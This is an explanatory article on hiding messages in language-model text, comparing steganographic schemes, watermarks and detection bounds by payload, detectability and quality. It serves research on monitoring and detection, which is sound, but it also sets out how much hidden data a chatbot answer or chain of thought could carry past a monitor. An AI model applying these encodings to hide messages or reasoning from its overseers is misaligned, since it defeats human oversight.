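# How much information can be hidden in AI-generated text: payload, detectability and text quality compared

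## How hidden signals in text are defined and measured

The standard model of a hidden message is the prisoners' problem, which the mathematician Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and passes on only those that look innocent. An ordinary cipher would not help them, because a page of gibberish would be enough to get them both punished. They need to hide their plans in letters that read like ordinary ones. Hiding the existence of a message in this way is called steganography, whereas cryptography hides only the message's content.

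Simmons already measured hidden communication in bits. In his version, the prisoners attach authentication bits to their letters so that the warden cannot forge one. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* explains that a sender with r bits of authentication can use l of them as a covert channel, which leaves r − l bits to guard against forgery and takes nothing away from the open message. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel is about as hard as breaking the underlying cryptographic algorithm.

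The same problem now arises with text written by a language model. The text can carry a watermark that lets a company recognise its own model's output, a secret message between two people, or information that leaks unintentionally. The warden's role is played by a monitor, a person or program that reads the model's output for signs of trouble.

### Where a signal can hide

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, and draws the next token at random from that distribution. Almost all the probability is on one token after "The capital of France is", while "She opened the" has hundreds of reasonable continuations, any of which would read well.

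When a language model picks a word by random draw, a reader can't tell from the sentence why it picked "door" rather than "letter". Someone who uses a secret message or key to steer the draw can therefore hide a signal without introducing odd words. Older methods started from a finished text, called the cover text, and swapped in synonyms or rearranged clauses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 148 methods, attributes the low capacity of that approach to how few places in a finished text allow a change. A model that generates the text from scratch has a choice at nearly every token.

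Entropy measures how much choice there is. For a distribution with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has 0.97 bits, and one that lands heads 99% of the time has 0.08 bits. The last coin has the lowest entropy because its output is "more predictable, and less surprising" (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015, *Hiding Information in Noise*).

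Entropy also limits how many bits a sender can hide without changing the distribution of the text. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a scheme that approaches this limit for certain simple sources. If a model's tokens average 2 bits of entropy, 100 tokens can hold at most 200 hidden bits, or 25 characters at eight bits each.

Watermarks also depend on the model's freedom to choose between tokens. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) has to assume that no token's probability comes too close to 1, because a nearly certain token comes out the same with or without the watermark. Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before a token is drawn, therefore affects the watermark's strength. According to *Signature filtering* (2026), a low temperature weakens the watermark by concentrating the choices on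 a few likely tokens. A higher temperature strengthens it but makes the text more random.

### Steganography, watermarks and covert channels

People use these three terms loosely, but the terms differ in who sends the signal, who can read it and who is not supposed to notice it.

| | Steganography | Watermark | Covert channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | A person or model with something to tell a particular receiver | The company that runs the model | A person or program inside a system that ought to keep a secret |
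| Key holder | Sender and receiver | The company, or a detector it trusts | Often nobody, since an agreed convention will do |
| Payload | A whole message, so as many bits per token as possible | One yes-or-no fact, or a short identifier | Whatever leaks, sometimes a few bits at a time |
| Who must not notice | The warden or monitor | Possibly nobody, provided readers see no drop in quality | Whoever guards the secret |

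A watermark has to survive editing, because its opponent typically knows it exists and wants to remove it. A steganographer's first concern is to keep anyone from suspecting that there is a message. A covert channel doesn't have to involve the words. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn point out in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002) that two people could communicate through the times at which they send emails, whatever the emails contain.

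These categories overlap. A watermark that carries a long identifier and that outsiders cannot detect differs from steganography only in its purpose. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin found a mathematical connection between codes for watermarking and codes for steganography.

### Payload, detectability and quality

Payload is the number of hidden bits, usually per token. Comparing payloads can mislead when two schemes run on different models. A payload of 1 bit per token is close to the limit if the model's entropy is 1.1 bits per token, but far below it if the entropy is 5 bits. The survey by Yan and colleagues therefore also lists entropy utilisation, the payload divided by the total entropy of the distributions from which the tokens came.

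Detectability is how well a given reader can tell text with a signal from text without one. Watermark researchers tend to report how many tokens a detector needs at a stated false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts it wrongly flags. Steganographers more often train a classifier on both kinds of text and report its accuracy, where 50% on an even mix is no better than guessing. This kind of testing is called steganalysis.

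Researchers measure text quality in several ways, none of which is satisfactory alone. The most common measure is perplexity. A separate model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity normally counts as better, though the figure depends on the evaluating model. Task scores, such as the share of maths problems solved or of programs that pass their tests, can reveal damage in text that still reads fluently. Human raters can judge fluency, naturalness and logic directly, and some researchers now use another language model as the judge. Most papers on steganography still use neither human raters nor a language model to judge quality, according to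 Yan and colleagues.

Text quality and detectability are different properties, because text can read well and still be easy to detect, or read badly and be hard to detect. For example, a model that always takes its most probable token produces text with very low perplexity that may read smoothly. But ordinary sampling often picks less likely tokens, so a few dozen tokens without one would reveal that the text was not sampled normally. Researchers have found this conflict between looking natural and being statistically normal in actual steganographic schemes, so some now report how far a text's perplexity departs from that of normal text in either direction.

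Conversely, text can match its reference distribution exactly and still look suspicious to people. Many experimental schemes stop generating as soon as they have encoded the whole message, so the text breaks off mid-thought. A reader would wonder about the ending even if every token came from exactly the right distribution.

Robustness, whether the signal survives editing, is sometimes a fourth term in the trade-off. It matters most for watermarks.

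### Two definitions of security

The older of the two standard definitions comes from Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, the full version of a 1998 conference paper. Cachin treats the warden as a statistician with two hypotheses. The letter in his hand came either from the distribution of innocent cover texts, P_C, or from the distribution of texts with a hidden message, the stegotexts, P_S. He can go wrong by accusing an innocent writer or by missing a real message. How well he can do depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

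D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The divergence between innocent texts and texts with hidden messages is the average, over innocent texts, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the innocent source is to produce each text than the source that hides messages. It is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical, and Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure. Language-model schemes that reach zero now exist. A system is ε-secure if its divergence is at most ε. A warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will then miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^−ε, with ε in bits, however much computing power he has. That is at least half the time if ε is 1, and at least 93% of the time if it is 0.1.

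Hopper, Langford and von Ahn thought it too demanding to require security against a warden with unlimited computing power, for the same reason that cryptographers seldom require it of ciphers. They define security through a game in which the warden tries to detect hidden messages. He may first draw as many samples of normal communication as he likes. He then gets access to a box that contains either the steganographic encoder or an ordinary source of cover text, and he may choose the messages for the encoder to hide. Finally, he guesses which of the two the box contains. His advantage is the difference between how often he answers "encoder" when the box contains the encoder and how often he gives that answer when it contains the ordinary source. A system is secure if no warden with limited time and queries gets more than a negligible advantage.

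The two definitions can give different results for the same system. Suppose the sender stretches a 128-bit key into a long stream of pseudorandom bits and scrambles the message with it before hiding it. A warden with unlimited time could try every key and check whether one produces a sensible message, so the two distributions differ and Cachin's divergence is not zero, but no real computer could finish the search. Hopper and colleagues proved that steganography secure by their definition exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography already relies on the assumption that they exist.

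Both definitions are only as good as their model of innocent text. Cachin gives the example of the one-time pad, a cipher whose output looks like uniformly random bits. It would be perfectly secure steganography if the prisoners normally exchanged random bits, "but no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption!" Hopper and colleagues assume a source that can produce fresh, independent samples on demand. They warn that a human writer may be unable to do this and that a real warden would exploit this. A language model fits the assumption much better because anyone with access can rerun it from the same prompt.

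Researchers compute published KL figures in two ways, and figures from one method can't be compared with figures from the other. Some researchers compare the next-token distributions before and after embedding at each step, then average the results. Others turn whole texts into numerical vectors, fit one bell curve to the ordinary texts and another to the texts with hidden messages, and compare the curves.

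### How much text a detector needs

When a signal is not perfectly hidden, a longer text gives the detector more to work with. A simple rule says roughly how much it needs:

tokens needed ≈ log(1 / false positive rate) / (KL divergence per token)

A detector that has the token probabilities for both marked and unmarked text can divide each token's probability in marked text by its probability in unmarked text and keep a running product of these ratios. If the text is marked, the logarithm of the product rises by an average of D per token, where D is the KL divergence of marked from unmarked text. For small biases, the reverse divergence is nearly the same. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) describes detectors that accumulate evidence in this way and flag the text when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false positive rate the user will accept. Unmarked text reaches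 that threshold with probability at most α, however many tokens the detector checks. Marked text takes about log(1/α)/D tokens to reach it.

Stein's lemma, a standard result that Cachin uses, implies that a better test will not do much better on long texts. If one of the two error rates is held below a fixed level, the other shrinks exponentially with the length of the text, and the KL divergence is the fastest possible rate.

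If a writer repeatedly chooses between two equally good words and a signal tips each choice to 60/40, the divergence per choice is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or 0.020 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). For a false positive rate of 0.001, the number of choices the detector needs is ln 1,000, or 6.9, divided by this divergence, which is about 340. If the signal tips each choice only to 51/49, the divergence falls to 0.0002 nats and the detector needs about 34,500 choices.

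For a small bias q away from one half, the divergence is close to 2q², so detecting a tenth of the bias takes about a hundred times as much text. *Baselines for Identifying Watermarked Large Language Models* (2023) uses the exact divergence in its bound on a detector's errors. A cruder test gives almost the same answer. *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2025) scores each token +1 or −1 according to whether the key favours it, and flags a text of N tokens if the average score reaches √(2 ln(1/δ)/N), where δ is the false positive rate. A 60/40 bias gives an average score of 0.2, which meets the threshold at about 345 tokens when δ is 0.001.

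The amount of text needed for detection depends far less on the false positive rate than on the bias, because the amount varies only with the logarithm of the false positive rate. Lowering that rate from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the text needed, to about 690 choices.

In practice, the rule still underestimates how much text detection requires. With 340 choices and a false positive rate of 0.001, even the best test misses roughly a quarter of marked texts. Catching 95 in 100 takes about 550 choices. Real tokens are rarely fair two-way choices. If one token in five offers such a choice and the rest are nearly certain, 340 choices require 1,700 tokens. The rule also assumes a constant bias. If the sender weakens the signal as the text grows, the square root law sets the limit instead.

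### Key holders and outsiders

The KL divergence in the rule depends on whether the reader has the secret key. If the writer is choosing between two equally good words, the key can supply a fresh random bit at each step to decide which word gets the 60% chance. A reader with the key knows which word is more likely each time, can count how often it appears, and has enough evidence after 340 choices. A reader without the key sees each word half the time, exactly as in unmarked text, so the divergence for that reader is zero at any length.

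A scheme is distortion-free if, to anyone without the key, its output follows the same distribution as normal sampling. The key holder can still test for the signal because text produced without the key is independent of it, so the favoured words should appear in that text only about half the time. A claim about how much text detection requires is incomplete unless it specifies whether the detector has the key.

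Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that both classical definitions compare a suspect text with a known distribution of innocent text. No such reference exists for a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Building one would require a collection of reasoning known to be free of hidden content, and identifying such reasoning is the original problem. Normal reasoning also varies considerably between models, so a reference taken from one model may be wrong for another.

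Anwar and colleagues propose measuring a text's effect instead of its distribution. Their steganographic gap is the difference between how much a text helps a reader who can decode it and how much it helps an equally capable reader who cannot. In principle, this measure can reveal even a message with zero KL divergence, if the receiver acts on it and the monitor can observe the results.

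## Steganography that leaves the model's output distribution unchanged

A sender who controls a language model's random draws can hide a message without changing the probability of any token. For a reader without the key, the KL divergence between the text with the hidden message and ordinary model output is then zero. The best schemes still use almost all of the model's entropy to carry the message.

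### Replacing random numbers with a message

To draw a token, a program divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each candidate, with lengths equal to the candidates' probabilities. It then generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it. The sender can form this number from message bits instead, provided the bits look random.

Ordinary messages are not uniformly random. In the usual eight-bit code, for instance, every English letter begins with a 0. The sender therefore encrypts the message first. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) use the one-time pad as an example in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*. The sender takes a secret key of random bits, as long as the message, and flips each message bit where the key has a 1. The encrypted message is uniformly random, whatever the original message.

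Suppose that after "She opened the" a model allows only four tokens, and that the sender gives each a code:

| Token | Probability | Code | Bits hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| letter | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| box | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| window | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The sender reads the encrypted bits from the left until they match a token's code, then writes that token. If the bits are 110010, the sender writes "box", which encodes the first three, and keeps the other three for the next token. The receiver runs the same model on the same text, gets the same four probabilities, and so knows that "box" means 110. After the last token, the receiver decrypts the bits with the key.

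Random bits begin with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 and 111 an eighth of the time each. Each token therefore appears exactly as often as in normal sampling. The average payload per token is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits, which is also the entropy of the distribution.

The codes work perfectly here because every probability is a power of one half. If a model gave one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the codes 0 and 1 would make the rare token appear half the time. The sender would hide a full bit where the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Four or five tokens chosen this way would be enough to detect the sender at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) illustrates this fault in an early scheme that used Huffman codes, which assign short strings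 to likely tokens and long ones to unlikely tokens, as in the table.

### Why entropy is the ceiling

The information that a text S gives about an encrypted message X is

I(X; S) = H(S) − H(S | X)

where H(S) is the entropy of the text and H(S | X) is the uncertainty about the text that remains once the message is known. If the message is perfectly hidden, the text has the same distribution as ordinary text and therefore the same entropy. The remaining uncertainty can't be negative, so the payload can't exceed the entropy of ordinary text. It reaches that ceiling when the sender spends every random choice on the message. A sender who wants to hide more has to change how often some tokens appear, and some schemes do.

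At first, it was unclear whether a perfectly hidden message could come anywhere near this ceiling. In one early method, the sender and receiver agree on a hash function, which turns any text into a short number. The sender then searches innocent texts for one whose number is the message. The method is perfectly secure for any kind of text, but a 20-bit message takes about a million attempts and a 40-bit message about a trillion.

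Wang and Moulin proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the payload of a perfectly hidden message can grow in proportion to the length of the text, whereas an imperfectly hidden signal has to become weaker as the text gets longer. Their proof assumes that the symbols of the cover text are independent draws from one known distribution. If the sender may write any text and the warden only reads it, the capacity is exactly the entropy per symbol.

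Capacity is lower when the sender must start from a given text and can change only part of it, or when a warden alters the text in transit. Suppose the cover text is a sequence of fair coin flips, each with 1 bit of entropy. A sender who may change only 10% of a given sequence can hide 0.47 bits per flip. If the sender can choose the sequence freely but a warden changes 10% of the flips, the capacity is 0.53 bits per flip. Requiring perfect undetectability does not reduce the capacity in this coin-flip case, because the best watermarking code under the same limits already produces fair coin flips.

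### From Meteor to the ceiling

Codes that assign each token a whole number of bits seldom match a language model's probabilities exactly. Arithmetic coding, a technique from data compression, works for any distribution. The sender treats the whole encrypted message as one binary fraction, such as 0.110010…, and divides the range from 0 to 1 among the candidates for the first token, in proportion to their probabilities. The sender writes the token whose part of the range contains the fraction, then divides that part among the candidates for the next token in the same way. Each token narrows the range in which the fraction can lie, until only one message fits.

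This method uses nearly all the entropy, but Yan and Murawaki describe two weaknesses. Software stores the shrinking range to a limited number of digits, which rounds the probabilities. The same message bits also decide several draws in a row, and reusing randomness this way can leave patterns that a detector could find.

Meteor, which Kaptchuk and colleagues published in 2021, removes the reuse by encrypting the upcoming bits afresh for every token, but this makes the payload smaller. From each token, the receiver learns only that the encrypted number lay in that token's stretch, and can recover only the leading bits that all numbers in the stretch share. In binary, every number between 0 and 0.5 begins with a 0, so a token with that stretch carries one bit. Numbers between 0.3 and 0.6 share no leading bit, so a token with that stretch carries nothing. Its appearance still gives 1.7 bits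 of information about the encrypted number, but the receiver can't combine them with later tokens because the bits are encrypted afresh each time.

Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, call Meteor the first practical provably secure scheme for language models. But when Yan and Murawaki ran it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they measured an average divergence of about 0.04 bits per token, which they attribute to rounding. At that rate, a detector that can compute the token probabilities would need only about 240 tokens to detect Meteor's output with a false positive rate of one in a thousand. Presumably the security proof applies to an ideal Meteor, not to the software they measured.

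Adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG) also dates from 2021. The sender sorts the vocabulary into groups of nearly equal total probability, uses the message to choose a group, and samples a token from it according to the model's probabilities. The groups' totals are almost never exactly equal, so this method also leaves a small divergence from the model's distribution.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that a scheme is perfectly secure, meaning it has zero divergence, if and only if it follows a coupling. A coupling is a table with a row for every possible encrypted message and a column for every possible text, where each cell holds the probability that the two occur together. Each row adds up to the probability of its message, and each column to the normal probability of its text.

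For example, suppose the message is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%. To send a 0, the sender always writes A. To send a 1, the sender writes B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time. Overall, A still appears 60% of the time. A receiver who sees B knows that the bit was 1, while a receiver who sees A knows that 0 is five times as likely as 1. On average, the token gives 0.61 bits of information about the message. Sampling normally from the model and ignoring the message is also a coupling, but it conveys no information.

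The coupling with the lowest joint entropy carries the most hidden information. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used this result to build iMEC (iterative minimum entropy coupling). It splits the encrypted message into blocks of 10 to 20 bits, tracks the probability of each block's possible values given the text so far, and couples the next token with the most uncertain block. In their tests, the output's divergence from the model's own distribution was no larger than the computer's numerical precision. The receiver can be very confident of the decoded message but not certain, and fewer than one bit in a million came out wrong.

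iMEC's drawback is that it needs a lot of computation. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best coupling exactly, so the scheme uses an approximation whose joint entropy is within one bit of the minimum. Even so, with 20-bit blocks, the extra computation took about ten times as long as running the model. Payload results also vary with the set-up. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues restricted GPT-2 to its likelier tokens and found that iMEC with 20-bit blocks used more of the entropy than arithmetic coding did. With the full vocabulary, Yan and Murawaki found that iMEC used 71% of the entropy and arithmetic coding nearly 100%.

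Discop, which Ding and colleagues published in 2023, is simpler. The sender and receiver use their key to generate the same random number r between 0 and 1 for each token. The sender uses r to select the token when hiding a 0, and r + ½ when hiding a 1, subtracting 1 if the sum passes 1. Both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the token frequencies stay normal. If the two numbers give different tokens, the receiver can tell which one the sender used. If they give the same token, the sender hides nothing at that step.

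The sender can hide more bits by using more shifts, but only if all the shifted numbers point to different tokens. In the example with "door", "letter", "box" and "window", r and r + ½ always do, but four numbers spaced ¼ apart never do, because two of them always fall on "door". The payload is therefore 1 bit per token, although the entropy is 1.75 bits. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) describes the limit as the minimum entropy, −log₂ of the highest token probability, which can be far below the ordinary entropy. A second version of Discop breaks each draw into a series of two-way choices, arranged as a Huffman tree. This recovers the full 1.75 bits in the example, but building a tree for every token is slow.

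Discop does not embed a bit when two values lead to the same token. SparSamp (Wang et al., 2025) instead uses later tokens to resolve the ambiguity. The sender uses a chunk of the message to shift the shared random number, and the receiver notes every chunk that could have produced the observed token. Later tokens rule out more of these chunks until one is left. The sender must wait until then to start the next chunk, which wastes some of the entropy.

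Two schemes from 2026 recover most of that loss. One is Yan and Murawaki's rotation range coding, which corrects a small bias in arithmetic coding. A 16-bit message is a whole number between 0 and 65,535, and a token with a probability of 0.65 covers the range from 0 to 42,598.4. That range contains 42,599 whole numbers, slightly more than 65% of the possible messages, so the token would appear slightly too often. Before each token, the sender therefore moves the number around the current range by a random fraction of the range's width, which both sides derive from the key. The number is then equally likely to be anywhere in the range, including between whole numbers, so each token has exactly its normal probability.

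Each token multiplies the width of the range by that token's probability. An n-bit message starts with a width of 2ⁿ and is complete by the time the width reaches 1, which takes about n/H tokens if the average entropy is H bits per token. The receiver works out the ranges from the tokens, then undoes the moves in reverse order. The measured divergence on GPT-2 was only about 10⁻¹⁴ bits per token even without the moves, so the main practical benefit of the moves is fresh randomness at every step.

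Pang and Bai borrow list decoding from the theory of error-correcting codes. The sender and receiver each keep a list of up to about a million candidates for the beginning of the message. For each candidate, they draw a token from the model's distribution using shared random numbers. The sender writes the token drawn for the true message, and both sides cross out all candidates with a different token. A token of probability 1/8 eliminates about seven candidates in eight, so it conveys three bits. Both sides then extend each remaining candidate with a 0 and with a 1 to refill the list. At the end, a 20-bit suffix known to both sides in advance identifies the true message, with a chance of error below one in a million.

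### Measured payload and detectability

Yan and Murawaki compared seven schemes on the same models. They generated 1,000 texts for each combination, hid a random 128-bit message in every text, and sampled from the full vocabulary at a temperature of 1. The Meteor and Discop figures below are for the versions that reorder tokens to raise the payload.

| Scheme | KL divergence on GPT-2, bits per token | Payload on GPT-2, bits per token | Share of entropy | Payload on Llama-2-7b, bits per token | Share of entropy |
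|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 0.00195 | 5.86 | 99.8% | 3.53 | 100.3% |
| ADG | 0.00016 | 4.81 | 81.6% | 2.41 | 68.1% |
| Meteor | 0.041 | 4.77 | 82.1% | 2.89 | 81.8% |
| iMEC | 0 | 4.16 | 71.4% | 2.48 | 72.4% |
| Discop | 0 | 5.58 | 95.2% | 3.33 | 95.7% |
| SparSamp | 0 | 5.74 | 96.8% | 3.38 | 98.1% |
| Rotation range coding | 0 | 5.93 | 100.0% | 3.57 | 101.4% |

Shares above 100% reflect chance variation in a finite sample. The best schemes differed much more in speed than in payload. On GPT-2, Discop hid 44 bits per second, SparSamp 1,268 and rotation range coding 1,555.

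The hidden messages had no clear effect on text quality. Median perplexity on GPT-2 was 82.8 with rotation range coding and 81.1 with ordinary sampling. On OPT-1.3b, another older model, texts with hidden messages had slightly lower perplexity. Yan and Murawaki also trained several classifiers on 5,000 pairs of texts from each model. The classifiers were right 47.7% to 52.6% of the time on texts from rotation range coding. Three human judges did no better, at 46.6% to 50.6%.

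Both texts in a pair had the same number of tokens, so the classifiers could not use length to tell them apart. A classifier score near 50% can't show whether a scheme has a small leak or none, so the claim of zero leakage depends on the proofs. In Pang and Bai's experiments, for example, a trained detector reached an F1 score of only 52% to 54% against Meteor, where random guessing gives about 50%. The F1 score combines missed texts and false alarms.

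### How much a chatbot's answer can hold

GPT-2's tokens average almost 6 bits of entropy because the model often spreads probability across many possible next tokens. The next token is much more predictable in models trained to answer questions. Pang and Bai measured three such models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, on a collection of user instructions, again using the full vocabulary and a temperature of 1.

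| Model | Entropy, bits per token | Payload with list decoding, bits per token | Share of available information | Detector F1 | Payload of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 98.4% | 50.1% | 793 bits |
| Qwen2 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 99.1% | 50.6% | 1,597 bits |
| Llama3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 99.2% | 51.2% | 673 bits |

The test texts had at most 800 tokens, so the last column is an extrapolation that multiplies the measured rate per token by 1,000. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-token answer could hold between 84 and 200 characters, which is a sentence or two. A hundred such answers could hold 8 to 20 kilobytes. A 128-bit encryption key fits in 22 tokens of GPT-2's output but would take about 190 tokens of Llama3's.

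The choice of scheme matters more at low entropy. The tree version of Discop, which used 95% of the entropy on GPT-2, used only 77% to 85% of the available information on the three chat models. When one token has most of the probability, different messages often lead to the same token, and any scheme that must settle its bits at that token loses them. SparSamp did better, using 87% to 93%. On Mistral it carried slightly more per token than list decoding, 0.81 bits against 0.79, but used a smaller share of the available information because its texts happened to contain more.

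These three models date from 2024, so their figures are only a guide to current chatbots. Entropy depends heavily on the task and settings. *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.48 bits per token for Qwen2 in a different set-up, more than twice the figure in the table. At that rate, 1,000 tokens could hold up to 3,480 bits. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes its most probable token, so there is no random draw to replace and the ceiling is zero.

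Many chatbots also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one, which lowers the maximum payload further. Qi and colleagues found that the entropy of a model called DREAM fell from 7.78 to 4.20 bits per token when they kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

### What the sender and receiver must share

The sender and receiver need to share a secret key beforehand, though a short key is enough against a warden with limited computing power. Rotation range coding also requires them to agree on the message length in advance.

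The receiver has to recompute every next-token distribution, which requires the same model, settings and prompt that the sender used. Pang and Bai assume that both sides can see the model's full distribution at each step. Someone using a commercial chatbot through its website generally can't see it or control the random draws. The prompt is also an obstacle if the sender is answering a private question that the receiver has never seen.

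Decoding can fail even when the receiver has the same model and prompt, because the receiver gets a string of characters rather than a list of tokens. The sender's model may have generated "unable" as "un" followed by "able", while the receiver's software reads it as a single token. From that point on, the receiver uses the wrong distributions, and the rest of the message will probably decode to nonsense.

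The sender can avoid this by removing ambiguous tokens from the candidates, but that changes the distribution, so the divergence is no longer zero. Of the six remedies Yan and colleagues compare in their survey, only SyncPool eliminates all such errors without changing the distribution. The computation it needs grows a little faster than the number of candidate tokens.

The sender's and receiver's arithmetic must also match. The same model can give slightly different probabilities on different hardware, and a tiny shift can move a number across the boundary between two tokens. Yan and Murawaki call this a serious risk for real use. They also had to compute at higher precision than the model's own numbers, because too little precision could make the receiver extract the wrong message.

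Zero divergence also helps only if the warden expects text from that model. Yan and Murawaki show that the distance between human writing and the stegotext is at most the distance from human writing to the model's ordinary output plus the distance from that output to the stegotext. A perfect scheme removes only the second distance, so a warden who can recognise AI-generated text may block the text without detecting a hidden message.

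All the schemes described so far need the text to arrive unaltered. A conventional language model bases each distribution on all the tokens before it, so one changed word can corrupt all the hidden bits that follow. Qi and colleagues address this with STEAD, which uses a diffusion language model. Such a model starts with every position blank and fills in several at a time, choosing their tokens independently of one another. STEAD hides the same bits in all the positions filled in one step, if there are at least three and each can hold at least one bit. The receiver recovers the bits by majority vote.

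At the remaining positions, the model samples tokens using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce, so the receiver can spot and repair altered tokens there. If someone has inserted or deleted a word, the receiver also checks neighbouring positions. When Qi and colleagues replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, STEAD recovered more than 80% of the hidden content, while schemes without such protection failed almost completely. Detectors again did no better than guessing.

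Robust schemes lose nearly all of the payload. STEAD carried 33 to 84 bits per 1,000 tokens, which is about 1% of the entropy and enough for four to ten characters. PSARS, an earlier robust scheme, carried 14 bits. A warden who lightly rewords every message can therefore limit a sender to a few characters per page without detecting anything.

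## Steganography that gives up naturalness for more payload

To hide more bits than the text's entropy, a sender has to make some tokens appear more or less often than they normally would. Early schemes changed these frequencies mainly because their codes were simple, but some recent ones do so to hide more bits.

### Coding over the likely tokens

In a scheme published by Fang and colleagues in 2017, the sender and receiver randomly divide the vocabulary into bins and label each bin with a string of bits. With four bins, each label is two bits long. The sender reads the next two bits of the message, finds the bin with that label and writes the most probable token in it. In a 2019 scheme by Yang and colleagues, the sender instead builds a new Huffman code at each step from a short list of the most probable tokens. Using fewer bins or a shorter list keeps the text closer to the model's most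 probable tokens but hides fewer bits.

Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019), in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, objected that both schemes aim to fool human readers but leave statistical patterns that a program could find. They proposed arithmetic coding, which can follow any distribution the sender chooses. The sender can therefore change the model's temperature or drop all but the most likely tokens, and then use the resulting distribution to hide the message.

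The earlier example, in which "door", "letter", "box" and "window" have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, shows how much naturalness each method gives up. The last column applies the rule for a detector with access to the token probabilities and a false positive rate of one in a thousand.

| Method | Payload, bits per token | Perplexity | KL divergence, bits per token | Tokens a detector needs |
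|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution unchanged | 1.75 | 3.4 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| One bit, using only "door" and "letter" | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Two-bit code for each of the four tokens | 2 | 4.8 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Arithmetic coding, temperature 0.5 | 1.19 | 2.6 | 0.18 | 56 |
| Arithmetic coding, temperature 2 | 1.94 | 4.0 | 0.063 | 157 |

Raising the temperature adds the most payload for a given KL divergence from the model's distribution, because it produces the distribution with the most entropy at that divergence. Small increases add little divergence relative to the payload gained, since the extra payload at first grows in proportion to the rise in temperature, while the divergence grows with its square. At a temperature of 1.1, the sender in the example gains only 0.04 bits per token, but a detector needs about 5,000 tokens to detect the change.

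Ziegler and colleagues tested the three methods on a medium-sized version of GPT-2. They gave the model the first three sentences of a news article and used each method to hide a random message in the next sentence it wrote. Arithmetic coding had the lowest KL divergence from the model at every payload between 1 and 5 bits per word. At temperature 1 with the full vocabulary, the divergence was 0.00000004 nats, far below the figure Yan and Murawaki later measured for arithmetic coding.

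They also asked people online whether each sentence was a likely continuation of the article. At up to 3 bits per word, more than half the answers were yes for both Huffman and arithmetic coding. At 1 bit per word, people rated the sentences about as highly as the real ones. They rated Huffman coding slightly higher than arithmetic coding, but the difference was not statistically significant. Arithmetic coding did best on the statistical test, with the lowest divergence, at about 4 bits per word and a temperature of 1, but its sentences fooled people only at 1 bit per word and a temperature of 0.4.

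Later schemes let the sender limit how much hiding data distorts the model's token distribution. *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* (2019) introduced "patient Huffman" coding, in which the sender calculates how much distortion the Huffman code would cause at each step. If it exceeds a set limit, the sender samples a token normally, hides nothing in it and tries again at the next step. *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (2020) applies a similar limit to arithmetic coding by changing the number of candidate tokens from step to step.

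### Hiding a text in another text of the same length

Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, describe a scheme that hides text without converting it to bits. The sender runs a language model over the secret text and records each token's rank in the model's list of candidates, ordered from most to least probable. The sender then gives the model a secret prompt on another subject and writes a new text by choosing, at each step, the token with the next recorded rank.

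Their example hides a complaint about Julius Caesar in a recipe for roast boar. The complaint begins "The current government has repeatedly failed", and the ranks of these six words are 1, 69, 77, 1, 40 and 3. The same ranks applied after the recipe prompt give "How lovely served with sweet roasted". A receiver who has the model and the prompt recovers the ranks from the recipe and uses them to regenerate the complaint. Both texts have the same number of tokens, and a laptop can process a paragraph in seconds.

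This exceeds the entropy ceiling by less than it seems to, because ordinary English is predictable and a language model can compress it to far fewer than eight bits per character. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that if the sender compresses the message with the same model that writes the cover text, the message and cover text will be of comparable length. Norelli and Bronstein add a simpler method and an exact match in length.

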